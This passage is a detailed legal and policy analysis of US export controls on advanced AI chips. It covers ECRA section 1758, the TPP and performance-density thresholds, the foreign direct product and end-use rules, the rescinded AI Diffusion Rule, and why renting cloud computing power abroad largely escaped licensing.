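The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved more slowly on the next candidate, automated peptide synthesizers, which build short chains of amino acids. In September 2022 it asked for comments on these machines because they could make it easier to produce toxins already under control (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It received five comments, according to the National Law Review. One commenter argued that the machines could not viably make toxins, with the minor exception of conotoxins, which come from cone snails.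 BIS then issued a proposed rule, which gave the public a second chance to comment before any control could take effect.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a quicker method, an interim final rule, to control a group of advanced technologies. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Several partner countries had already introduced similar controls, although the relevant multilateral regime had not. BIS cited section 1758 as the reason the United States would still ask the regime to add the technologies, and it created a new series of control list entries for items that partners control outside the regimes.

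This is the latest rule with a clear link to section 1758. BIS issued major rules on AI chips in 2025 and 2026, but there is no sign that it used the section for them.

### Too slow, or properly narrow?

Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" under ECRA. More than two years after the 2018 notice, BIS had not published a final list of emerging technologies or settled on a method for foundational technologies. The expert committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020, although Congress had recommended a meeting at least every 120 days. Meanwhile, companies could keep exporting technologies that BIS had named as possible risks. Inside Cybersecurity's *U.S.-China commission report rips Commerce Dept. over implementation of controls* reported that several lawmakers also said the department was misapplying ECRA by not releasing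 lists.

Rafaelof was also concerned about foreign investment. CFIUS relied on the missing definitions to decide which investors had to file, and American AI start-ups had attracted just over $17 billion from abroad in 2019 and 2020. But the figure includes investment from allied countries, so it is weak evidence of how many risky deals escaped review. CFIUS could also act without a filing. In May 2020 it stopped the robotics company Ekso Bionics from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, even though BIS had not identified any robotics technology under section 1758.

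Pelter replied that section 1758 was never going to produce a separate list, because BIS adds the technologies it identifies to the existing Commerce Control List. The text of the statute is consistent with this, since it requires the government to identify and control technologies but does not mention a separate list. His answer on foundational technologies was weaker. BIS had received about 80 comments on them and was preparing proposals for the regimes, but three years after the Act passed it had not issued any controls on them. He pointed instead to controls on sales to Chinese military users, which BIS had widened in 2020 and which he said served the same objective. When the Commission pressed him on foundational technologies, he called the subject "a blinking bright light on my radar", Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported. He attributed some of the delay to the pandemic, which had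 led several regimes to cancel their activities in 2020.

His main defence was the Act's preference for controls that several governments share. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives another reason for this preference, which is that effective controls must not put American exporters at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Research in many emerging fields is spread across several countries, and Pelter described China as a near-peer competitor in many of those fields. Controls with specific technical limits are also easier for other governments to adopt and for companies to follow.

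Pelter's best evidence came from satellites. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial spacecraft as munitions, while other countries kept them under looser dual-use rules. The American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. In a 2014 study, companies reported losing between about $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012, and one called itself "the supplier of last choice". The companies had an interest in blaming the rules, and other factors may have contributed to the fall in market share. Still, the example shows how foreign customers can respond when one country controls a product much more strictly than its competitors do.

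The argument for multilateral controls is weaker for chips because the regimes exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons. Wolf (2021), who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, told the Commission in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that, with rare exceptions, neither the regimes nor the export laws of American allies have a mandate to deal with rivalry between great powers. A toxin fits easily into the Australia Group's work, but it is much harder to persuade a regime to control a chip that millions of ordinary businesses could use and that might also help China's armed forces catch up.

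BIS had other tools for dealing with China, including adding foreign companies to the Entity List, which named about 420 Chinese entities when Pelter testified and 787 by January 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has ‘No Big Gaps’ in Technology Controls, Official Says* (2024). These tools probably reduced the pressure to use section 1758, but they did not satisfy the Commission. MLex's *US commission recommends new export control regime to crack down on China* (2025) reported that by November 2025 the Commission was recommending that Congress merge several agencies into one body for export controls and sanctions.

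### Which power supports the chip controls

AI chips had been on the list of candidates since 2018 and chipmaking equipment since 2020, so BIS could have used section 1758 when it restricted sales of both to China in October 2022. It appears to have used ECRA's general power over items instead. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened those restrictions, cites the Act as a whole and describes the 2022 controls as a way to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on chip manufacturers and packagers, again gives national security as the purpose.

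A citation of the whole Act technically includes section 1758, so it does not settle whether BIS relied on that section. But BIS named the section when it acted on toxins and peptide synthesizers, and again in September 2024. The procedure for the chip rules also differed. BIS imposed the 2022 controls and then asked for comments on "the newly imposed measures", whereas it proposed the toxin controls before adopting them. This suggests that BIS did not use section 1758 for the chip rules, but does not prove it, since BIS also skipped the proposal stage in September 2024.

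The general power suited the purpose better because BIS could act without warning, aim the controls at particular countries, and did not have to propose them to a regime that might reject them. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* called the controls issued since 2022 novel because they responded to strategic threats from China and Russia, unlike the traditional controls based on the regimes' lists. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, also separated China from the identification of emerging technologies, listing them as different items among four "critical challenges" in *Estevez Testimony*.

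The Act does not make its process for emerging technologies the only way to control them. BIS also has a general power over any item subject to US jurisdiction, and Congress said in the statement of policy in the U.S. Code that the search for critical technologies "should be in addition to" traditional updates of the control lists. One could object that BIS should not use the general power to avoid the public comment and the duty to weigh the effect on American research that Congress required in the process for emerging technologies. That objection would be hard to bring to court, because Congress exempted ECRA from the usual provisions for judicial review.

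The summary of the November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), does not mention section 1758. Relying on that section would not have solved the legal problem with cloud computing, because it covers the same three events as the general power.

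## How the authority was applied to advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts advanced chips by combining several legal tools, most of them under the Act's general power over items. It introduced the main ones in an interim final rule on 7 October 2022, which covered AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. BIS was concerned about China's military modernisation and surveillance, and about how such chips could improve the calculations used in weapons design.

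The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 sets of comments on the rule. A year later it rewrote the parts about chips in a second interim final rule (BIS, 2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. A companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2023), covered chipmaking equipment.

### Measuring a chip's computing power

Exporters need a test that they can apply to a chip before they ship it. BIS chose the chip's peak speed at the arithmetic that AI models use. The October 2022 rule multiplied the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, but commenters pointed out that there were several ways to count operations. In October 2023 BIS replaced that measure with total processing performance (TPP), which has a fixed formula:

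TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in training an AI model. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work with several bit lengths, uses the highest total.

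Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,840. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the formula gives the same result for them (2 × 990 × 8). If the formula left out bit length, an exporter could halve the chip's score by quoting its 16-bit speed.

TPP can also measure a whole shipment or data centre. Licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in the items they want to export, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. A server with eight H100s totals about 127,000. The November 2026 rule sets its limit on remote access at 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

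### Why BIS added performance density

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the older version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's computing power but slower connections, so sellers did not need a licence to supply it to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could be nearly as good for training AI models, and it dropped the connection speed requirement.

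A limit on TPP alone would have left another way around the controls. A company could have split the H100 design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800. A buyer could then have linked the four to get the computing power of one H100. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.5. Each smaller chip would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, and so the same density.

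The October 2023 limits combine the two measures:

| TPP | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The four smaller chips would fall in the second row, alongside the H100 in the stricter class.

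A manufacturer can still avoid the limits by spreading less computing power over more silicon, but the buyer then needs more chips and more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just under the limits in the last two rows of the table.

BIS left out chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Otherwise the density limits would have covered more ordinary graphics cards as the cards improved. BIS also created a licence exception for the less powerful 3A090.b chips and for the fastest chips sold for other uses. It let sellers ship these chips to China if they notified BIS first and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

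TPP does not measure memory, which can limit how fast a chip answers users' requests, so in December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Some products could also fall under more than one entry on the control list. A server with built-in encryption, for example, might belong under an entry for encryption equipment instead of 4A090. In October 2023 BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine such entries, so that adding encryption to a server does not remove the restrictions on the chips inside it.

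The thresholds identify sensitive goods, but a high TPP does not by itself make any transaction illegal. The owner of an H100 in Texas can use it there without an export licence. Other BIS rules determine which movements of the chip require a licence.

### Rules about the destination

In October 2022 BIS required a licence to send the listed chips to China, and in January 2023 it added Macau. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes), except those that also belonged to the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam were among the newly covered countries, but Israel was exempt.

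The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to these countries because it feared that companies there would pass the chips on to China. It did not want to stop sales to the countries themselves, so it adopted a presumption of approval for most applications for sales outside the D:5 group and Macau. Sales to China faced a presumption of denial, as did sales anywhere to a covered company. In January 2026, BIS relaxed the policy for some sales to China but kept the licence requirement.

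The rule had an exemption for know-how. It did not require an American chip designer to get a licence to share controlled chip technology with a Chinese engineer in its California office, even though the Act would have let BIS treat this as an export. BIS asked for comments on whether to keep the exemption.

A destination rule covers listed items sent to, or transferred within, particular countries, so it can easily miss a buyer elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were outside the three groups. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how they became leading importers of advanced chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Some of the demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to these four countries and Brazil.

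### Chips made outside the United States

Many of the chips that BIS wants to control never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and other firms in Asia build them into servers. A server can go from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia without any American company shipping it.

BIS reaches such a server through the foreign direct product rule. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains, there are several versions of the rule, each for a particular combination of products and destinations, buyers or end uses. In general a foreign-made item must meet two conditions:

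- its maker used specified American technology or software directly, or made it in a plant where a major component, such as an essential machine, came from such technology or software;
- it is going to a listed destination or is connected with a listed company or end use.

An item that meets both conditions is "subject to the EAR", and BIS can require a licence for it just as it can for an item made in the United States. An item that meets only the first is usually outside the regulations. TSMC can therefore use the same American machines to make chips for washing machines without those chips becoming subject to the EAR.

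The October 2022 rule created one version for advanced computing chips going to China and another for supercomputers, and it widened an existing version for companies on the Entity List. In October 2023 BIS extended the version for computing chips to the three country groups. BIS also applied that version worldwide when a covered company was a party to the transaction, such as the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user.

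The version for the Entity List can cut off a company that designs chips but has no factory. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reported that even a foundry outside the United States would need a licence before delivering chips made for these companies.

A foundry may not know how powerful a customer's chip is, because the customer designed it. A January 2025 rule therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres. The foundry must treat these chips as controlled unless it can show otherwise in one of the permitted ways. Before the rule, a designer's false description could more easily have got a powerful chip past the controls.

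The December 2024 rule went further for chipmaking equipment. It can cover a foreign-made machine because the machine contains a chip that could not have been made without American technology. BIS defended this reach by citing the Act's purposes, including restricting items that would add to a rival's military potential. Those purposes explain why BIS wants to control the machine, but they are weaker evidence that Congress meant a single chip to bring a Japanese or Dutch machine under American jurisdiction. The Act does not define the limits of that jurisdiction.

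Even at its widest, the foreign direct product rule applies only to products, though these can be digital. A Chinese company that designs an AI chip with American software creates technology that is subject to the regulations, and it may need an American licence to send the design to a foundry abroad. The December 2024 rule also classified software keys, which unlock a program or a piece of hardware, under the control list entries that match what they unlock, so a company that emails a key to a foreign customer is exporting software.

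### Rules about the end use or the customer

End-use controls apply when an exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask obvious questions. BIS publishes warning signs, called "red flags", that exporters should look into.

The October 2022 rule created end-use controls for supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach that speed. Many chips and computers below the 3A090 limits need a licence if they are going into such a machine. For a factory that makes advanced-node chips, the control can cover any item subject to the regulations,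 including a pump or solvent that is not on the control list.

These controls originally applied only to activities in China and, from January 2023, Macau. They did not stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan, for example, from ordering H100s. By 2023 BIS had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained such chips.

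BIS therefore added a requirement based on the customer's headquarters. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations requires a licence when the exporter knows that a listed chip or server is "for an entity that is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country, or for one "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" such a place (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The D:5 group has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The headquarters requirement applied in the countries the destination rule left out, so together the two rules covered sales to these companies worldwide.

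In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it wanted to stop covered companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train AI models. Its example was a cloud provider headquartered in China with servers elsewhere. Such a provider would need to acquire chips, so a seller would need a licence. BIS also described the controlled items as "destined for" covered companies.

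The regulation was harder to apply to a Japanese cloud provider that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese customer. The word "for" in the regulation could include buying chips on someone else's behalf, but the regulation did not expressly mention rented computing power. In the 2023 rule, BIS asked cloud providers whether it should write further regulations, such as a duty to identify their customers. It adopted a wider reading of "for" in November 2026.

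The word "headquartered" was also unclear. A company may have its legal seat in Singapore, its senior managers in Beijing and its shareholders in several countries. BIS corrected the 2023 rules in April 2024, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* notes that the corrections gave no guidance on how to decide where a company is headquartered.

Both kinds of end-use control apply only when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item. The customer's identity or plans then determine whether the sale needs a licence.

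### Limits on American engineers and executives

A foreign company can also equip a Chinese chip factory entirely with goods that the regulations do not cover. BIS made this harder in October 2022 by requiring US persons to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

The October 2023 rule spelled out which activities count as support. A US person needs a licence to authorise a shipment of foreign items to such a factory, to deliver the items, or to service them there. Servicing includes inspection, testing, calibration and repair. For example, an American engineer who works for a foreign toolmaker may need a licence to repair its machine in a Shanghai factory, even if neither the machine nor its parts are subject to the regulations. Clerical work is exempt, as is carrying out a decision that somebody else has approved. BIS also said that a foreign employer breaks the rule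 only if it knows that a worker is a US person and is violating the control.

Some commenters warned that foreign companies would avoid hiring Americans. Others said the rule was too easy to escape, because an engineer could give up American citizenship, work in China and later return to the United States through a spouse who was still a citizen. BIS replied that it had no power over immigration but that nobody should assume they could come back.

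One commenter asked BIS to drop the limits on people and rely entirely on its jurisdiction over items. BIS refused because it wanted to use its "full set of regulatory tools". A licence requirement for a chip still applies after a foreign company buys the chip, whereas a requirement for an engineer depends on the engineer's nationality, residence or location. BIS does not need jurisdiction over the equipment involved in the engineer's activities.

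BIS wrote this control for chip factories. The agency did not impose a similar general ban on Americans who help Chinese companies train AI models. Such a ban would have covered many employees of cloud providers.

### Letters to individual companies

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on individual companies through "is informed" notices. According to WilmerHale, BIS uses these notices to tell a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to certain people or destinations. The company then cannot argue that it did not know of the risk.

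BIS used such notices for AI chips before it had any general rule for them. Nvidia disclosed that on 26 August 2022 the government had told it to get a licence before selling the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. The government said the chips might go to military users. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar notice. The October 2022 rule followed about six weeks later and applied to all exporters.

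In April 2025 the government used the same method for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. This time it cited the risk that Chinese buyers might put the chips into a supercomputer. The license requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory or connection speeds, neither of which counts towards TPP. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

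A notice takes effect quickly, usually before its recipient can comment. But it does not bind competitors that have not received one, and outsiders may not know its exact terms. A notice works by restricting sales. The letters to Nvidia covered particular chips and places, and a company that only rents time on the same chips would not be exporting them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork for the most powerful chips with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send 3A090.a chips almost anywhere, with exceptions based on the country and the quantity. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes it as a three-tier system.

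The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered there could receive the chips without a licence if they certified that they met the conditions. The bottom tier contained Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where BIS would normally refuse a licence.

Most countries, including India, Poland, Israel and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier. BIS would normally approve exports to a middle-tier country until it reached its allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. Outside that allocation, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and a trusted data centre operator could qualify for much more if it met security requirements.

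The regulations also limited American cloud companies. A company with "universal" trusted status could build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment, but it could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top tier of countries and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. These limits would have slowed the construction of very large foreign data centres even if their owners were American.

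The rule rationed computing power between countries, but it still relied on controlling hardware exports. BIS could count the TPP of chips shipped to Poland, but it did not count the computing power that Polish companies rented from data centres in Texas.

BIS also added a control on unpublished model weights if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. It classified these weights as technology under a new entry, 4E091, because a developer can copy them and send them abroad. A foreigner who uses a chatbot receives its answers but not its weights.

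According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply. Chip companies and several foreign governments objected to it. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

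### Doubt about the older requirements

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement. CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations, still showed the 25% cap in August 2026. An exporter who read the official text would have found a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved some of the older requirements, which made it harder to tell which parts of the text BIS was still enforcing. Until January 2025 the licence requirement for sales to covered companies was in section 744.23. The rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips (the ".a" items) into the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6, and left the part covering less powerful ".b" chips where it was. If BIS was no longer enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter might conclude that it could sell an H100 to a Chinese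 company's subsidiary in Japan without a licence, but still needed one to sell the subsidiary a weaker chip.

That result would have made little sense as policy, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig said confusion across the industry may have led to accidental violations. Its *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advises exporters to review past sales made on the assumption that the pause was broader.

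The pause was also open to legal challenge. Pillsbury reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, in November 2025 whether the press release announcing the pause was a "rule". The office decided on 12 May 2026 that it was. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a rule to Congress before it can take effect. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought the practical effect was probably small because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. But the decision added to the uncertainty for exporters.

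On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance that exporters still needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to covered companies in any foreign country. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not apply to it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered servers and other ".z" items containing these chips.

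BIS was right that the 2023 requirement came first, and there was no sign that the agency had intended to abolish it. But its explanation did little to help a company that had read the press release literally and sold chips in the previous year. The move between sections may also have made the requirement stricter, because the 2023 version applied only if the exporter had knowledge of the customer's headquarters or parent. Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could now enforce the requirement "on a strict liability basis", meaning it could penalise an exporter for an honest mistake.

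Under the guidance, "bona fide" data centre operators that already had the chips and otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. The guidance also did not mention renting the chips to covered companies.

The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the country allocations and the control on model weights, and restored the licence requirement for the three country groups. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept one of the broadest parts of the old framework, the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. A chip made in Taiwan with American tools can therefore be subject to US regulations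 wherever it goes, even if exporting it there does not require a licence.

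## Why renting computing power fell outside the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled its approach to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, long before it restricted any AI chips. An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS tells a company how the regulations apply to the facts the company has described. It is not a rule, and the answer may change if the facts do. Even so, cloud companies cited the first of these letters for more than fifteen years as proof that they could rent out computing power without a licence.

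### The advisory opinions

BIS (2009) wrote that letter on 13 January 2009 to a company that had asked about cloud computing and "grid" computing, an older way of running programs on many scattered machines over the internet. The company described a service close to today's infrastructure as a service (IaaS), with customers storing data or running programs on the provider's machines. Customers usually needed only open-source software to connect, and the provider could not see what they were running.

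The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commodities, software and technology. BIS reasoned that a provider supplying only computing capacity sends its customer none of these, so the service is not subject to the EAR. BIS added that the provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

The EAR can still apply to what a provider sends along with the service. A provider that sends software subject to the EAR to a customer has exported that software. Manuals, instructions and consulting that teach the customer to use the system also count as technology subject to the EAR, unless they are publicly available.

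BIS also considered whether an American provider is the exporter when a foreign customer uses its machines to produce controlled data and then downloads it. The regulations defined an exporter as a person in the United States who has the authority of a main beneficiary of the transaction and controls the sending of the item. The provider did not meet this definition because the main benefit goes to the customer, who is abroad. BIS concluded that the provider was not the exporter unless it was acting as the customer's agent. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that this approach put the burden of compliance on the user. That made enforcement harder, since American investigators can reach a provider in the United States more easily than a user abroad.

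The next opinion, dated 11 January 2011, covered the provider's staff. An Indian engineer who maintains servers in Virginia might be able to see a customer's controlled designs, which would ordinarily raise the question of a deemed export. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS decided that the provider did not need deemed export licences for such employees because it was not the exporter of its customers' data.

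BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns online shops whose customers use finished applications on the shop's servers instead of downloading them. A company had asked BIS about certain encryption software that it needed a licence to send to some foreign governments. BIS replied that the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so nobody exports the software and there is no basis for requiring a licence.

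BIS also considered a copy of the software that a company had lawfully exported to a private operator abroad. If a foreign government agency used that copy over the internet, BIS wrote, "no reexport of the software would take place". The agency could therefore use a program that it would have needed a licence to receive. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a third country is in almost the same position, with chips in place of software.

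Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreign user works with a cloud program exactly as if it were on a hard drive at home. This is a good policy objection, because the user gets the same capability either way. But BIS's reading fits the word "export" better, because someone who downloads a program, unlike a remote user, can copy it, study it and keep it after a falling-out with the seller.

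Companies welcomed the result. DeButts (2014) wrote that the third opinion completed the guidance on how a provider could lawfully serve customers abroad without export licences. Latham & Watkins credits it with letting software as a service (SaaS) grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer's visit as a possible export.

### The definitions of 2016

The regulations still did not directly discuss cloud computing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) pointed out. BIS changed this with its final rule *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect on 1 September of that year.

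The 2016 rule mainly helped companies that store controlled designs in the cloud. A provider may move a customer's files between data centres in several countries, and each border crossing could otherwise have been an export. Under the rule, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the owner encrypts it from end to end, using a federal standard or something equally effective. Nobody outside the sender's and recipient's own organisations may have the means to decrypt it, and the owner may not intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. An export still occurs if somebody later gives a foreign person the password or key and so reveals the contents.

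This exemption concerned a user's own technology and did not directly address rented processors. But BIS explained in the same document that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it, because the technology must actually be revealed. A customer who runs a program on a remote H100 learns how fast the chip is but very little about how to make one, so ordinary use would not release the technology behind the chip.

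Two commenters asked BIS to explain how the regulations treated services. BIS answered that the EAR "do not control services as such", except for the restriction on US persons who assist missile, chemical weapons or biological weapons programmes and the ban on servicing an item in connection with a violation. BIS said companies did not otherwise need to analyse services separately. This statement carries more weight than the advisory opinions because BIS published it with a final rule, after public comment, and did not limit it to one company's facts.

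The same rule nevertheless gave a basis for arguing that a change of renter could be an in-country transfer. Until 2016 the definition of an in-country transfer did not expressly mention end use. BIS now defined it as any change in end use or end user within the same foreign country, and Congress used nearly the same words in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) two years later. Four commenters complained that exporters could not know about or control such changes. BIS replied that a license approves the use described in the application, and that it might not have approved another use. Neither the 2009 nor the 2014 opinion discusses whether a new renter could be a new end user.

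### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, all subject to the EAR, for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. It rents all of them to a company headquartered in China, whose engineers in Beijing use them to train a commercial AI model.

The sale to the Malaysian company is an export if the chips leave from the United States and a reexport if they leave from another country, such as Taiwan. Its destination did not trigger a licence requirement, because BIS did not extend that requirement to Malaysia until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The order has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million, small enough for the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for smaller orders even if BIS had enforced that rule.

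The rental is harder to fit into the regulations. It does not look like an export, because the chips stay in Malaysia. The Chinese company sends in its program and data and gets its own results back, so under BIS's 2009 reasoning the provider has sent it nothing. When training ends, the model's weights may be sent to China. Even if BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, it would not have covered these, because it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform that many, even at the chips' peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second each.

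The rental is not a reexport of the chips either, because a reexport would require them to move from Malaysia to another country. In the nearest precedent, the 2014 opinion, BIS found no reexport even though the remote user was a government that could not freely receive the software.

An in-country transfer is the most plausible candidate because it does not require the chips to move. The Chinese company chooses the programs that run on the chips, so in ordinary speech it is using the chips. If that makes it the end user, the Malaysian company has transferred the chips to a covered company and needed a licence to do so.

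There are good reasons to doubt that the rental is an in-country transfer. The Malaysian company owns the chips, maintains them and can cut off the customer. It bought them to rent out, so taking on a customer does not obviously change their use, just as a hotel room's use does not change when a new guest checks in. If every new customer were a new end user, a large cloud company would be making in-country transfers constantly. BIS's published statements on cloud services before November 2026 also weighed against treating the rental as a transfer. The argument for a transfer would be stronger if the Malaysian company had told the seller that it would use the chips for its own weather forecasts and then rented them to the Chinese company instead.

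The end-use controls depend largely on what the seller knew. The control on supercomputers in China does not apply to a machine in Malaysia, and 1,000 H100s would fall well short of its performance threshold. The headquarters requirement, which covers chips sold "for" a covered company, comes closer to applying. If the Chinese company had reserved the whole data centre before the sale and the seller knew it, the seller was arguably supplying chips for that company. If the seller knew only that its customer ran a cloud business, the requirement probably did not apply. If the Malaysian company found its Chinese customer a year after delivery, there was no new sale to license, so BIS would have had to treat the rental itself as a transfer.

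The controls on people add little here. The Malaysian company is not a US person. An American engineer on its staff is a US person, but training a commercial model is not among the six subjects for which the Act restricts US persons' activities. The ban on servicing items does not apply either, as long as nobody has violated the regulations in connection with the chips.

On these facts the Malaysian company could generally rent out the chips without a licence. Law firms described the law in the same way. In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* advised that US export controls did not generally prohibit data centres from selling remote access to customers in places where the chips would need a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips by renting capacity abroad. WilmerHale was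 a little more cautious, calling the treatment of indirect access "less settled" than that of direct exports.

### An American owner, a military customer, or a download

An American cloud company could also have rented the chips to the Chinese company, through a Malaysian subsidiary or directly through a branch, because a commercial model is not one of the six restricted subjects. Renting it chips in Texas would have been even less like an export, because those chips had never left the United States.

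American companies still faced other constraints. The 2009 opinion warned that a provider might need a licence from the Treasury Department to serve certain countries or persons, even if the export rules allowed the service. Freshfields made the same point in 2026 and added that these restrictions could limit what a data centre offered or how far Americans took part.

A military customer makes a larger difference. If the Chinese company is training a model for a military intelligence agency, an American who knowingly helps it needs a licence, even if no controlled item changes hands. BIS had already said in 2009 that cloud services were not exempt from this kind of control. It accepted that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, but said that a US person still could not provide it knowing that it would directly assist certain weapons programmes.

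This restriction depended on who worked at the data centre and what they knew. If the Malaysian company employed no Americans, the control on US persons would not apply to it. Any Americans it did employ might not know what the customer was doing, since a provider often cannot see its customers' programs. An American manager could not ignore strong signs of military work, but BIS did not require cloud providers to look for them. In 2009, it advised providers to consider a user's location if they knew that the user would be involved in certain missile activities.

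The restriction covered military intelligence but not the rest of the armed forces, because BIS's July 2024 proposal to widen it was not binding.

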